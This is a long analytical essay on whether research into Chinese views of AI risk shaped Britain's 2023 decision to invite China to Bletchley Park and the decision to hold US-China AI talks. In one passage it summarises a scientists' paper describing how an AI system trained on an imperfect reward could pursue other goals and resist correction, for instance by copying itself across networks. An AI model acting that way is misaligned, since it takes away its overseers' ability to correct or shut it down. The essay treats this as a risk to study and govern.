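# How analysis of Chinese AI safety views influenced Western decisions to include Beijing in AI safety diplomacy

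## What was decided, and how can one tell whether analysis influenced it?

In the second half of 2023, Britain and the United States each decided to include China in their diplomacy on AI safety. Britain invited Beijing to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. The United States agreed to hold government talks with China on AI risks, which took place in Geneva the following May. Before these decisions, researchers in Britain, the United States and China had published work on how Chinese scientists and officials saw those risks, and some had urged governments to talk to Beijing. The order of events alone does not show that this research influenced the decisions.

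### The two decisions

The main dates are these:

- 7 June 2023: Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- 19 September 2023: Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirms that Britain has invited China, as Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*.
- 26 October 2023: Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden confirms that China has accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).
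- 1 November 2023: on the first of the summit's two days, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI.
- 15 November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting at Woodside, California, agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for the first intergovernmental talks on the subject.

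The United States resumed such talks in 2026, and that September Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

About fifteen weeks passed between the announcement of the British summit and the confirmation that China was invited. In its June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Government promised a meeting of "key countries" but did not name them. It added that Sunak would stress to Biden the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" in building an international framework for AI. Because that phrase referred to the framework rather than the guest list, it does not rule China out, but nothing else in the announcement suggests that China would be invited. Ministers may have planned to invite China from the start without saying so,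 or they may have decided over the summer.

The American decision to hold talks dates from the Woodside summit in November 2023. The White House summary of the Geneva meeting traced the talks to what the two presidents had affirmed at Woodside. Research published between the summit and the Geneva meeting in May 2024 could have affected the agenda, but it came too late to affect the decision to hold talks.

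### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

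Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. The governments at Bletchley used a milder phrase, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment refers to whether a system does what people intend it to do.

Export controls are the US rules, in force since October 2022, that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) dates the first, narrower semiconductor restrictions to 2020, under Trump, and counts four expansions under Biden. One of these came in October 2023, between the British invitation and the summit. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a commentary published by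 the London institute Chatham House two days before the summit, gave the new restrictions as a reason why Beijing might still withdraw. The controls have kept changing alongside the diplomacy, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new US curbs on AI chips in November 2026.

Diplomats number talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the meeting in Geneva. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics and think-tank researchers. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) uses the terms this way for American and Chinese talks on AI. *Peace Terms* (United States Institute of Peace, 2011), a glossary, also records a looser use of "track 1.5" for cases where officials authorise private people to negotiate on their behalf.

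A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. Each side writes its own, and the two need not agree.

### The analysts

Engagement-oriented analysis is research on Chinese views of AI risk that recommends, or that others use to argue for, government talks with Beijing about that risk. Four organisations produced much of this research.

Garfinkel and Heim suggested in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the summit might be "a critical and fleeting opportunity to bring China into global AI governance". The piece appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Concordia AI (formerly Concordia Consulting), a Beijing-based social enterprise, works on AI safety and reports on the Chinese field in English. It states in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, that it has no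 government funding or affiliation. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank in Washington, called the British invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct". The Brookings Institution, also a Washington think tank, has run a track 2 dialogue on AI in national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which it describes in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

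The label "engagement-oriented" describes an argument's conclusion and does not imply that the people who made it were biased, just as "hawkish" would not prove bias in someone who read the same documents and advised against talks. Work that carries the label can be guarded. In a study of China's new AI safety body, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found experts who "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks", but also listed reasons why the body might struggle to work with the United States, including hawkish attitudes in both countries. Some of the work qualifies only because of how others use it. Concordia's October 2023 report on AI safety in China, summarized in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, had the stated aim of closing a gap in foreign knowledge of Chinese thinking, and a reader could accept all of it and still oppose inviting Beijing.

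These organisations are not wholly independent. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, is also a policy affiliate of GovAI, according to the contributor's note *Brian Tse* (2025), published by SCAI. Two of the researchers who worked with Siddiqui and colleagues listed GovAI as their affiliation, and the team took some of its Chinese government documents from Concordia's report. An official who heard the same point from GovAI and Concordia had therefore not necessarily heard it from two separate sources, though these ties do not make any of the findings wrong.

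### Four tests of influence

Whether a piece of analysis affected a decision comes down to four questions, about timing, access, matching reasons and necessity.

The easiest thing to check is whether the analysis was available before the decision. The published version of Concordia's report came out in October 2023, too late to influence the British invitation, which Cleverly had confirmed in September, but early enough for Woodside. The study by Siddiqui and colleagues came too late for both, since the team collected its documents in April 2024. Publication dates can mislead in either direction, though. A government usually decides some time before it announces, so analysis published before the announcement may still have come too late. Researchers also discuss their findings before publishing them. Garfinkel and Heim drew on a workshop of experts that GovAI had already hosted, so the participants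 heard the ideas before the public did.

Analysis passes the test of access if it reached the people deciding, or someone who briefed them. Publishing a report online doesn't show that any official read it. Better signs are a meeting, a citation in a government paper, or an author who goes to work for the government. Researchers who study unofficial dialogues call this step "transfer", meaning the spread of a dialogue's effects from its participants to outside policies and institutions. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, cites an earlier survey of more than 100 dialogue projects that the institute had funded. Over half of those projects aimed to build relationships, and only about a third aimed to produce proposals that official talks could adopt. A dialogue may change how an official thinks about the other side without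 leaving any written record, so this kind of access is easy to miss and also easy to exaggerate. Fisher and colleagues call some of the evidence on whether dialogues work "dubious". Their review concerns groups in long-running conflicts over identity, a different setting from two governments discussing AI.

The reasons British ministers gave for including China match the case analysts had made, but the match is only weak evidence of influence. Cleverly said that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as VOA reported in *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Chatham House quoted Sunak as saying that there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". A minister could have reached this view without any research on Chinese opinion, since China is plainly a leading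 AI power. A match would be stronger evidence if the stated reason included something the minister could hardly have known without the analysis, such as what Chinese scientists had been writing about loss of control.

The hard question is necessity, meaning whether the government would have decided differently without the analysis. A hypothetical case shows why favorable evidence on timing, access and matching reasons does not settle it.

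Suppose a government is planning a conference on a polluted river and has to decide whether to invite the country upstream, with which it is on bad terms. In January, the development bank paying for the conference tells the ministry that it will withdraw the money unless the upstream country attends. In March, an institute publishes a study showing that scientists upstream are worried about the pollution too, and in April its director briefs the environment minister. In May, the minister invites the upstream country and tells parliament that the river worries scientists on both sides of the border. The minister would have sent the invitation without the study, but used it because it was a better reason to give parliament than the bank's demand. An outsider who knew about the study, the briefing and the speech, but not the bank's condition, would credit the institute with the invitation.

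Necessity is a strict test of influence. If the study and the letter would each have been enough alone, neither was necessary, but it would be odd to say that neither mattered. An analysis that wasn't necessary to the decision can still change something smaller, such as how early the invitation went out or how well the minister could defend it. Anyone who claims influence should therefore specify whether the analysis changed the decision itself, its form, or the public case for it.

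Direct evidence that the analysis was necessary to the decision would be a record of an official who was leaning against including Beijing and changed their mind after a briefing, or drafts of a guest list from before and after a briefing. Without such records, the practical approach is to look for another reason, like the bank's letter, and ask whether it was strong enough to produce the decision on its own.

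### The evidence and its weaknesses

Interviews with the people involved come closest to showing whether a decision depended on the analysis, because an interviewer can ask what would have happened without it. The answers are still guesses, and people give them after learning how the decision turned out and whether they want credit for it. An official may play down an outside paper to present the decision as the government's own, while an adviser who wrote the paper may be tempted to exaggerate its influence.

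Speeches and answers to parliament are useful because they date from the time of the events, but ministers choose reasons to suit their audience. When an MP asked what assessment the technology department had made of the invitation's effect on national security, the minister Paul Scully began with the government's general policy on China, which was to protect British institutions, align with partners, and engage where that serves the national interest (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2023). That policy would fit almost any decision about Beijing, so we can learn little from this opening about how ministers reached this one.

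Readouts are good evidence of what a government wanted on the record. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. It also records Biden's insistence that advanced American technology not be used against US security. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), also reported an agreement to hold talks but did not mention risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement on the summit vaguer on AI than the American readout. After the Geneva talks, Newsday reported that American officials raised China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese side rebuked Washington over restrictions. A reader with only one side's text would have a lopsided idea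 of the meeting. The American summary of Geneva lists the agencies in both delegations, which helps with the question of access, but it does not show whose papers the officials had read beforehand.

The remaining evidence is what organisations write about their own role. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings wrote that its dialogue with Tsinghua had worked discreetly for about five years, "in part to help lay a path" for the two governments to talk directly. That phrase describes an aim, and the official talks that followed do not prove that the dialogue achieved it. The participants know best what took place in the meetings, but Brookings ran the dialogue with money from two foundations, and an organisation that depends on donors has an interest in showing that its work had effects. Discretion may have made the meetings useful, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

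Internal memos and successive drafts of a guest list would be better evidence than any of this, but governments rarely publish such papers while the people who wrote them are still in politics. Britain normally releases its files only after about twenty years.

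## What did the analysts say about China before the decisions?

The government files are closed, but the analysts' publications are public and dated. Cleverly confirmed the British invitation on 19 September 2023. The longest study of Chinese thinking on AI safety, and the two most detailed warnings that Chinese and Western scientists signed together, came out in the following six weeks. Before 19 September, the case for including China rested on a blog post, a one-sentence statement, a newsletter and some press commentary.

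### The case before the invitation

The fullest early version was the GovAI post by Garfinkel and Heim. In *On the UK Summit* (2023), a review of the event, Mowshowitz dates the post to 10 July 2023, about a month after Sunak announced the summit. The post came out of a GovAI workshop held without government involvement and under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop was about what the summit should achieve in general, and most of the post's ideas, such as commitments from AI companies and annual follow-up meetings, would have made sense with or without China.

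The argument for inviting Beijing starts from China's AI capabilities. Garfinkel and Heim called China the world's third major AI power. They wrote that every other state's security could suffer if China did not adopt responsible safety policies, and that export controls would probably only delay its ability to build dangerous models. They concluded that global AI governance would "likely fail if it does not ultimately include China".

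Because the word "ultimately" leaves room to bring China in later, they needed further reasons to invite it to the first summit, and they gave two. The first was that other venues were poor substitutes. The OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the G7 and American-led meetings would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. The second was that Chinese policy had a temporary "plasticity". Beijing was still writing its rules and working out its public positions, and it would be harder to influence once it had settled them. A government is also more likely to adopt a framework if it sees itself as a co-creator. If this is right, an invitation to the second summit would have been worth much less than one to the first.

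The post contains very little evidence about Chinese opinion. Garfinkel and Heim mentioned that prominent Chinese academics had signed a recent statement on extinction risk, and that Chinese actors were signalling interest in global governance. They also reported that one specialist, Fynn Heide, thought the summit could influence China for the better, but they did not give his reasons. Heide, a GovAI researcher who followed Chinese AI policy, is the only participant they named, and he had volunteered for it.

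One attendee disagreed that China should be invited, arguing that its presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim acknowledged that other governments and organisations might be less keen to attend, that participants might quarrel more, and that people might avoid some subjects in front of Chinese representatives. They thought side meetings would solve part of this, and that the British could ask other likely guests for their views. They concluded that the right decision depended on weighing these drawbacks against the value of having China there. This is milder than the post's subtitle, which calls the opportunity "fleeting".

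Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, put the case more bluntly in a newspaper interview published on 23 August (O'Callaghan, 2023, *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*). He said that a summit without China might do harm, since Beijing could conclude that the West was "trying to weaponise AI against it". In another passage, a speaker describes future AI as "humans vs machines" rather than East against West, and is sure that China would accept an invitation. The wording leaves it unclear whether the speaker is Tegmark or Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak. The speaker also threatens to withdraw his praise of Sunak if China is not invited, which points to Tegmark, so the passage is not reliable evidence of Clifford's views.

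The most careful work on China from that summer made none of these arguments. It was Sheehan (2023), *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published the same day as the GovAI post. Sheehan examined China's three main sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, and found that controlling information was a central goal of all three. He wanted foreign governments to study the rules closely because they would affect the technology China exported, and because regulators elsewhere could learn from tools such as China's registry of algorithms. His case did not depend on any Chinese official worrying about losing control of AI.

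### Concordia's report

Concordia AI released *State of AI Safety in China*, a report of about 160 pages, on 23 October 2023, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. In an interview for the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said it was responding to influential people who had presented AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Concordia wanted to find out how much China did care and whether it would act. Brian Tse added in the same interview that Chinese specialists followed Western safety work daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about Chinese work.

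The report separately covers domestic regulation, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion. This is useful because the findings differ a good deal from one subject to the next.

Concern was clearest among experts. A few leading Chinese scientists had voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016. More academics discussed these worries after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 they were a common topic of debate. Some experts appealed to "bottom-line thinking", a Chinese idea that Concordia compared to the precautionary principle in European policy. Concordia also counted at least 13 notable laboratories with recent papers on AI safety, though the researchers who had built safety tests for Chinese models were not testing for dangerous capabilities.

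The state and the companies had done less. China had strong regulatory tools, including the algorithm registry and security reviews, but was not using them against frontier risks. Concordia argued only that it could do so later. Companies had been largely passive, and the tests they had published mostly concerned truthfulness and toxic content. There were some signs of interest lower down in government. Concordia pointed to measures from the Beijing city government that called for benchmarks to assess the safety of AI systems, and suggested that national policy might follow, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai. In diplomacy, the national government had shown interest in keeping humans in control of AI, but it clearly preferred to discuss the subject at the United Nations.

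Concordia admitted that it had little evidence on public opinion, since the surveys were old, small or badly worded. One survey suggested that both the Chinese public and AI scholars saw existential risks in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) but thought that China should develop it anyway. Concordia inferred that both groups believed the risks were controllable. This is a reason not to treat concern about the risks as a wish to slow down.

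Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an updated edition, applied a stricter standard to its count of laboratories, including a group only if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three frontier safety papers in roughly the past year. Five of the original 13 groups dropped out for lack of relevant publications. After merging two groups and adding four new ones, Concordia had 11. It also found that the number of papers was rising quickly, so the lower count reflects the looser standard used in 2023 more than any decline in research. The updated edition leaves out military AI, the subject on which a government worried about China as a rival would most want information.

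According to the same edition, Tse gave the 2023 report to other people attending the Bletchley summit, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. The organisations named are think tanks, a company and an industry body, and none is a government department. Concordia does not date the briefings, so some or all of them may have come after Woodside.

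### What the scientists signed

The first and shortest of the joint warnings was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released at the end of May 2023. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified the three, among more than 370 signatories, as Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A week later, Deborah Yao's *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight* (2023) reported that China itself had joined the call, although the three professors had signed as individuals and the Chinese government had not signed.

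A signature on one sentence reveals little about what the signatory expects to go wrong or wants done about it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared that October under a slightly different title, is much more specific. It describes how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers train the system with a reward signal that captures only part of what they intend, so it learns to pursue something else. A capable enough system might then resist correction, for instance by copying itself across computer networks. The paper calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Four of the 24 original authors were prominent Chinese academics: Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

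Xue and Gao are the paper's closest links to the Chinese state. Concordia AI noted that both sat on an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry, and Sheehan had already listed Xue's institute at Tsinghua among the bodies whose ideas fed into Chinese rule-making. So these scientists had a channel to officials. The rules that had come out of it by then dealt mostly with content, labels and the treatment of users, and the paper can't show whether concerns about loss of control were also reaching officials this way.

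The third warning came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang convened at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, published the full statement in English and Chinese the day before the summit opened, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They called for compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines. Where the English has "may pose", the Chinese has a verb closer to "will pose", so the warning was not softened for readers in China.

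These are serious commitments, but they come from a small number of senior people. The three names TechNode gave, the October paper's four co-authors, and the four Ditchley signatories from Chinese institutions add up to 11 signatures from seven people. Ya-Qin Zhang signed all three texts, and Yao and Zeng signed two each.

The analysts also helped produce some of the evidence that they and others cited. Heide, the specialist in the GovAI post, signed the Ditchley statement and was its press contact. Concordia co-hosted a full day of talks on AI safety at a major Beijing conference in June 2023, and its report then cited that conference as a sign that frontier risks had become a common topic in China. The concerns could still be sincere, and the Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that experts from this circle might even be influencing China's leaders. But the number of statements and conferences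 in 2023 partly reflected how active their organisers were.

### What officials had said

The best evidence of Chinese officials' views available before the British invitation was a speech that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave in July 2023 at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Zhang called for making sure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" and warned of misuse by terrorists. Concordia AI reported on the meeting in the first issue of its newsletter, which covers events up to mid-August. It took his remarks on human control as a sign that the Chinese government was aware of extreme risks and concerned about them.

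There are reasons to read the speech more cautiously. The ambassador may have been repeating an established phrase when he said that humans should stay in control of AI. Sheehan lists the idea among the ethical norms that the science ministry's expert committee issued in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", and Concordia AI explains that the standard Chinese term for AI safety covers protecting AI systems from attack. An official who calls for more *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or leaked data. Zhang Jun also used the speech to accuse a "certain developed country", plainly the United States, of obstructing the technological progress of others.

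Zeng Yi spoke at the same meeting and went further, telling the council that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". He was one of seven members of the science ministry's committee, but his remarks were separate from the ambassador's. His June article in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023) also ran in the state-owned *Global Times*, so the authorities tolerated such views from a government adviser, though they may not have shared them.

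Concordia AI wrote that the willingness of the Chinese government, "or any" government, to act meaningfully on extreme risks "remains to be seen". It also described a draft AI law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published in August, which would require companies to have measures against loss of control before they could get a permit for the riskiest systems. It added in a note that people did not generally regard the academy as a key influence on Chinese AI policy.

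Mowshowitz was still uncertain after the October statements. He wrote that people said Yao and Zhang helped to shape China's AI strategy, "but I do not know how much that is worth".

### The five claims

The table compares the dates of the main texts with the day Cleverly confirmed the invitation. All of them came out before the Woodside summit of 15 November, so all were early enough to have influenced the American decision.

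| Text | Date in 2023 | Distance from 19 September |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | End of May | 16 weeks before |
| Zeng's article | 4 June | 15 weeks before |
| Garfinkel and Heim | 10 July | 10 weeks before |
| Sheehan on Chinese regulation | 10 July | 10 weeks before |
| Concordia's first newsletter | Late summer | A few weeks before |
| Tegmark's interview | 23 August | 4 weeks before |
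| Concordia's report | 23 October | 5 weeks after |
| Bengio and colleagues | October | After |
| Chatham House | 30 October | 6 weeks after |
| Ditchley statement | 31 October | 6 weeks after |

The case in these texts consists of five claims: Chinese experts are worried; officials are willing to talk; early inclusion shapes China's policy; governance fails without China; and shared fear allows practical cooperation despite rivalry. These are separate claims, but people often treated evidence for one as evidence for another, as when a headline referred to a few signatories as "China".

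The best-supported claim is that Chinese experts are worried. Garfinkel and Heim held this view, Concordia documented the worry, and the scientists expressed it themselves. It is less clear how far the worry extends beyond a small and distinguished group. A good survey of Chinese AI researchers that found few of them concerned would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if the same scientists stopped voicing concern as soon as the subject lost official favour, since that would suggest the authorities had been permitting it for reasons of their own.

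There was less evidence for the claim that officials were willing to talk. Garfinkel and Heim pointed to the signals from Chinese actors. Concordia pointed to the speech in New York and, by late October, to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced on 18 October and which calls for AI to stay under human control. The claim is modest, since a government can talk without intending to change anything. It would be false if Beijing turned down invitations, sent people with no authority to discuss the subject, or broke off talks over an unrelated quarrel. But Concordia also found that China preferred the United Nations, so a refusal to meet Washington alone might be an objection to the forum rather than to talks.

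Only some of the analysts held that early inclusion shapes China's policy. Heide held this view, the "plasticity" argument rested on it, and Tegmark made the related argument that exclusion breeds suspicion. The evidence was thin. Garfinkel and Heim plausibly described how governments behave but gave no earlier case in which an invitation had changed Chinese rules. There was some sign that the rules could change. Concordia AI reported that regulators had finished their chatbot regulation in three months and dropped the draft's requirement that training data and output be truthful. But it associated the looser text with a growing interest in developing AI and mentioned no foreign influence. The claim about early inclusion would look wrong if China took part from the beginning and then built its own framework that reflected little of what it had signed. Nobody can observe what would have happened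 if Britain had left China out, but China's response to AI principles that the G7 wrote without it offers a rough comparison.

Garfinkel and Heim argued that governance fails without China, and others repeated the point that autumn. Petropoulos put it most strongly in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, a newspaper column from the week before the summit. In November Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* called talks between Washington and Beijing "crucial to any international consensus on frontier AI governance". This claim depends on what China can build, not on the opinions of Chinese scientists. Of the analysts' claims, it is the closest to the reason Cleverly gave in public. It would count against the claim if the United States and its allies reached an agreement that kept the main risks in check without Beijing, or if export controls held China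 so far behind that its systems no longer mattered to anyone else's safety.

The most ambitious claim is that shared fear allows practical cooperation despite rivalry. Tegmark wanted the West to join forces with China, the Ditchley signatories asked governments to cooperate on shutting down dangerous systems, and in October Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made a similar case to American readers in *Foreign Affairs*. Concordia AI said only that extreme risks "could be" an area of shared interest. The fears on record were those of scientists, but governments would have to do the cooperating. Fear also doesn't always lead to cooperation. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, warned in May 2023 about losing control of advanced AI and urged the leading countries to write rules together, but in the same speech he described taking part in the rule-making as the way to gain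 "discourse power" in a global competition. The claim would fail if years of meetings produced agreed wording and complaints about chips but no shared safety tests or warnings of accidents, even if everyone involved was sincerely afraid.

Chatham House didn't use this claim in its case for the invitation, which rested on China's technical strength, its detailed regulations and Britain's ambition to become a technology superpower. Sheehan had not relied on shared fear either. A year later, Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition.

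## Why did Britain invite China to Bletchley Park, and did the analysis matter?

James Cleverly confirmed China's invitation without saying when the government had decided on it. Ministers' statements and press briefings from that summer narrow down the date. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, later gave an insider's account of the decision.

### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

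Downing Street seems to have applied the June announcement's word "likeminded" to the guest list as well as the international framework. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, reported the next day that the prime minister's office had spoken only of inviting like-minded countries, suggesting it would leave China out. In September the Financial Times also described the summit as first meant for "like-minded countries". When a journalist asked that month whether China now counted as one, Sunak's spokesman pointed to the government's existing policy on China and did not dispute the premise, according to Hughes. This suggests the plan changed over the summer, unless officials were letting reporters expect a smaller summit until they were ready.

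Politicians began pressing for China's inclusion at once. Devlin quoted two Conservative chairs of House of Commons committees, who spoke a month before the GovAI post appeared. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, said that China "absolutely" should attend, because AI's dangers would cross borders and strict rules would need everyone's agreement from the start. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's AI capabilities better and to seek global standards.

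A better-known call came in July from Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, at a Tony Blair Institute conference in London. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023), Vallance said that it was "never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas", and that the Chinese were doing important work on AI and "raising some legitimate questions" about how to respond to it. His first point was about China's strength. The second comes close to the analysts' claim that China shared the concern, though Vallance did not say whose questions he meant.

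On 10 August the government named Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as Sunak's representatives to prepare the summit. That day *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, listed China's participation as an open question. Less than two weeks later Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, wrote that China "ought to be" there, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). He conceded that tension between Beijing and Washington would keep military AI off the agenda.

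Cleverly flew to Beijing at the end of August, the first foreign secretary to go in five years. Sunak's spokesman told reporters that he did not expect AI to come up and that the summit's guest list was not final, according to The National's *Mutual respect is key as James Cleverly meets Chinese leaders in Beijing* (2023). But in the official readout, the UK government's *Foreign Secretary’s meetings with China’s Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023), Cleverly, Vice President Han Zheng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agree on AI's potential and on "the need for global coordination to mitigate risks". The readout does not mention the summit, and because it is a British text, it may make the agreement sound warmer than it was. Still, Cleverly now knew that two of China's most senior officials would discuss the risks of AI.

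The government confirmed the invitation on 19 September but had not yet settled what China would be invited to do. Hughes reported that Sunak's representatives were still working out with Beijing and other governments how each would take part, and Downing Street would not say whether the invitation was for Xi himself. Later that week, Dowden told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" China's role and had held "positive conversations" about it. Five weeks later he announced that Beijing had accepted, but LBC reported him saying that ministers would wait to see who turned up.

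### Clifford's account

Clifford described these events in *Matt Clifford*, a 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He said the government's position "early on" was that an international conversation about governing AI "wasn't credible" without China, "or at least" without Britain inviting China. Beijing might have refused for all sorts of reasons. Not everyone in Sunak's party liked the decision to invite China, but Clifford thought it was right.

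He and other members of the summit team then spent time in Beijing, where he found that they were "pushing on an open door", probably more so than any of them had expected. Relations between China and the West were tense, especially over technology, yet both companies and officials wanted to talk. The British tried to invite a range of Chinese voices, and Beijing was keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend, which Clifford had not taken for granted.

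It is hard to tell what Clifford meant by "early". He said he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. Ten weeks before the summit's last day, 2 November, is 24 August. If the decision came early in his time on the project, it fell in late August or the first days of September, around the time of Cleverly's trip. The spokesman who said on 30 August that the list was unfinished may then have been telling the truth. But Clifford was already advising Sunak on technology in June, and he spoke of "the UK government's position", so he may have been describing a decision others made before he joined. In that case Downing Street kept quiet about a settled decision for weeks, as governments often do before a delicate visit.

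Clifford had helped carry out the policy and considered the summit worthwhile, so he had reason to make the decision sound firm and principled. But he volunteered the unflattering detail that his team had misjudged the mood in Beijing, and he did not claim to have had any special insight into Chinese thinking before he went. His remark about the open door also fits the little that China said publicly. Two days before Cleverly's confirmation, the state-owned newspaper *China Daily* ran an editorial headlined *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), presumably because its editors wanted China fully included. Clifford did not explain why such a willing government took until late October to accept. Beijing may have been bargaining over its role, or it may have been slow to choose a delegation.

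Sunak has said publicly why he invited China but not how he reached that decision, so this account of it relies heavily on Clifford. A second account from Black, a Foreign Office official, or Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, would strengthen it.

### Did the analysis arrive in time, and did it reach anyone?

The date of the decision is uncertain, and the GovAI post came early enough to influence a decision in late August but too late for one in June.

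Officials certainly knew of one earlier text, the extinction statement. In its June announcement, the UK Government cited a warning that dozens of experts had issued the week before, which was plainly this statement. But it cited the warning as a reason to hold a summit and did not mention the three Chinese signatures.

Contact between think tanks and the summit team is harder to trace. GovAI had held its workshop without the government, and Garfinkel and Heim wrote their post before ministers had shared detailed aims for the summit. The post may have reached officials afterwards, since it was public and addressed the question they faced. But Garfinkel and Heim were not reporting the views of insiders and did not claim to have briefed any.

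Chatham House also worked with Microsoft on "research and convening" before the summit, according to its director, Bronwen Maddox. She said this while opening an event on Britain's role in governing AI, where she thanked Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute as partners (Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*). Her remarks show that the think tanks and technology companies were talking to one another, but not that any of them discussed China with the summit's organisers.

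Carnegie's contact with the British is the best documented. A week after the summit, its president, Cuéllar (2023), wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that Carnegie staff had worked with the British "behind the scenes" to support parts of the event and "discern critical issues". He wrote that Carnegie had argued for an international panel of experts on the state of the science, helped to sketch a possible AI institute and advised on how to make it succeed, and urged governments to commit to testing advanced models before release. Carnegie also attended the final closed session with Sunak and other leaders.

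Cuéllar's list does not include the invitation to China. The plain reading is that Carnegie advised on what the summit should produce and left the guest list to the hosts. Cuéllar was writing to show what an institution like his could do for diplomacy, and he counted China's attendance among the summit's successes, so he had good reason to mention the invitation if Carnegie had helped to bring it about. Such advice would have been natural, since Carnegie employed Sheehan, the specialist on Chinese AI rules. Still, an American think tank might prefer not to boast of having urged an ally to invite Beijing, and "critical issues" is broad enough to cover a conversation about China.

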